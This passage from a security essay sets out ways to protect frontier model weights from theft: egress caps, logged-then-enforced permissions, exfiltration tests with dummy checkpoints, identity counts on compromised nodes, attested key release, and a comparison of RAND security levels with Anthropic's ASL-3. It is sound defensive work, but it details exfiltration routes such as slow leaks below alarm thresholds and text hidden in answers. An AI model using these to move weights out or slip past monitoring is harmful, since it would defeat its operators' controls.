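The loose cap comes before per-job identity because it works against hostile code in any job. If the company limited its outgoing connection to 10 Mbit/s, about 27 times the normal cluster's average, customers wouldn't notice, but stealing the uncompressed flagship would take nine days instead of 2.2 hours. Stealing a tenfold-compressed copy would still take only 22 hours. The busy variant would gain less from a cap at ten times its average output, which would let the full weights out in six hours and a compressed copy in about 36 minutes, so that company should move on to steps 3 and 4 quickly.

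Step 3 causes less disruption if the storage system at first allows the requests that the new permissions would refuse, and only records them. After a month or so, the company can correct the permissions and start enforcing them. The recording period should be long enough to include jobs that run rarely, such as a monthly evaluation or a recovery from backup. Otherwise, engineers may discover a missing permission during an emergency and respond by giving the job access to everything.

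A company aiming for SL2 could stop after steps 1 and 3. For SL3 it needs step 4 and at least basic monitoring of outputs. Recomputing answers goes beyond anything RAND listed in 2024, but it takes so little compute at a low sampling rate that a company with a public service should probably do it.

Some of the work for SL4 and SL5 has to start on the first day, years before the company will use the results. Thiergart and colleagues say that AI companies must approach chip makers while a new accelerator's architecture is still open to change, because they can't influence it later. RAND advises finishing one level at a time, but says a company that needs a higher level within a few years should begin the slowest measures alongside the easier ones. This early work takes money and security engineers' time, but it hardly affects researchers.

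### Testing a job that may read the weights

Companies often test access control by giving a tester a low-level account and seeing whether he can reach something valuable. In the example cluster, he might take over a dashboard, request the flagship and be refused. That is worth checking, but it reveals nothing about hostile code in the inference server. A second test should therefore start inside a job with valid access:

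1. The company creates a dummy checkpoint of 1 TB of random numbers and protects it with the same access rules as the flagship. Random numbers don't compress, so the tester can't make the transfer look smaller than it is.
2. It runs a copy of the inference server that loads the dummy file into memory and answers requests with a small public model, so that the output monitors have real text to examine.
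3. The tester adds his own code to a library in the server's image. If the reviewers catch it, the company records that and lets the code through anyway, because the test is about what happens next.
4. The tester tries to send the dummy data to an outside machine that the company controls. The staff who watch for alarms don't know about the test.
5. He records how much data arrives, when the first alarm sounds, when somebody acts on it and when the transfer stops.

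The company should decide before the test what counts as failure. Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft gives a pass mark for this test, so the numbers here are a proposal. With tenfold compression, a useful copy of the flagship is 100 GB. RAND was unsure in 2024 whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be of any real use to a thief. A cautious rule is therefore to count the test as failed if more than 1 GB, or 1 percent of that copy, gets out.

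| Capacity available to the tester | Time to send 1 GB |
| --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s, no cap | 8 seconds |
| Busy variant, spare capacity under its 74 Mbit/s cap | 3.6 minutes |
| Normal cluster, spare capacity under its 740 kbit/s cap | 6 hours |

With normal output, an on-call engineer has time to investigate an alarm and disconnect the server. In the busy variant, only an automatic cutoff is fast enough, and customers will lose service whenever a false alarm triggers it.

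A patient thief would send much less at a time, so the tester should also start slowly and raise the rate each week until somebody notices. Suppose the company wants a theft to take at least two years, by which time a newer model will probably have made the flagship less valuable. The controls fail if the tester can send more than 137 MB a day without being caught, since a compressed copy gets out in two years at that rate. The 137 MB threshold happens to equal RAND's suggested SL4 limit for an uncompressed terabyte.

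The tester should try each route separately: a direct connection, a log processor that can reach the internet, and text hidden in answers. He should then try all three at once, because small leaks can each stay below their own alarm while their total is too high. One successful detection proves little, since even if the staff catch 30 attempts out of 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The staff also get better at spotting a test they have seen before, so the tester has to vary his methods.

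At SL3, RAND calls for testing by a strong outside team with access to the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. The July 2026 intrusions also began in a test, which is a good reason to use dummy data and agree on a way to stop the test immediately.

### Counting the identities on one machine

The next test measures what an attacker could reach from a compromised node. The company first predicts which identities someone with root on that node could obtain. The tester then gets root, collects every identity they can and tries each one on the storage system. The test fails if the tester obtains an identity the company didn't predict, because the company's count of the ways to reach the flagship is then wrong.

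On an ordinary node that runs dashboards and log processors, the company also fails the test if the tester obtains any identity that can read the flagship model's weights. On a machine reserved for the inference server, the tester will obtain that server's identity, as the company should expect. The company fails there if he also obtains the identity of a fine-tuning job running on another machine, or if the storage system accepts a stolen identity from outside the cluster.

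The company can also time how long it takes to cancel the stolen identities. This matters less than the count, because a thief may have read the whole flagship before anyone reacts. The company should repeat the test for each type of node and whenever the rules for issuing identities change. It should also run a separate test on the node that hosts the SPIRE server, in which the tester tries to create a new identity with access to the flagship.

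### Exfiltration tests and independent layers

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft bases its bandwidth cap on NIST's control SC-7(10), which also requires exfiltration tests but lets each organization decide how often to run them. The draft doesn't set a frequency either, and it lists the right bandwidth threshold as an open question. A company could therefore claim to follow the control by running a single easy test every few years.

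RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. A reasonable schedule would be an automated test every week and after every network change, and a manual attempt by outsiders once a year. The automated test can catch an exemption that an engineer forgot to remove within days of its creation, while outsiders are more likely to find a route that nobody thought to include in the automated test.

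The hardware cap is supposed to hold even if nobody detects the theft, so the testers should get the network administrators' passwords, and the staff should ignore every alarm. The testers then send as much dummy data as they can through every exit at once. The company fails if the total received outside exceeds the cap by more than measurement error, if any route bypasses the counter, or if the testers raise the limit without physical access to the device.

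The tester tries separately to defeat attested key release. He requests the key with an image he has changed by one byte, with a build the company has withdrawn, with a recording of an earlier valid exchange, and from an unapproved machine. The company fails if the key service releases the key in any of these cases. An approved image that contains hostile code will still get the key, and only the first test covers that case, not these attempts.

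The company should test its controls separately because RAND asks for independent security layers, each of which the security team believes would hold even if all the others had failed. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and treats the failure of any one of them in a test as a failure of the whole system.

Per-job identity can be one of those layers against an intruder who has broken into a dashboard, but not against hostile code in the inference server. A company that counts identity and an egress cap as its two SL3 layers therefore has only the egress cap against hostile code in that server.

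### Where developers stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that implementing all the SL5 measures would probably require help from the national security community. Many of the experts it interviewed thought organizations had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at leading AI companies fall short of SL5. The SL5 Task Force expects that, on the present path, the industry won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Its assessment doesn't establish whether a particular company is at SL2, SL3 or SL4.

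The March 2026 draft aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and to let companies switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its acknowledgments include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the draft says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement shows interest in the work but doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, most insiders, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. RAND's similarly named SL3 includes insider threats without an exception for sophisticated insiders, so meeting ASL-3 doesn't show that a company meets SL3.

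In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them, and he doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team at one of its cloud providers, whose staff control the machines. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

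The disagreement partly depends on whether a cloud provider's administrator counts as a sophisticated insider, whom the standard excludes, or as part of an espionage team, which it covers. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter. Under it, no third-party service should have access to the weights, and any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the AI company itself. Clinton's reply covers what Anthropic requires but not Habryka's doubt about whether the protections would work. Outsiders can't settle that without evidence such as results from a test in which someone plays a hostile cloud administrator.

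Anthropic has since changed the Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the ASL-3 commitment. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A customer or regulator who relied on that pledge now has more reason to ask for test results.

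The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was in effect an unplanned identity count. If a company's planned test found that one set of cloud credentials gave access to 956 secrets, the company should treat the result as a failure, even if none of those secrets gave access to the weights.
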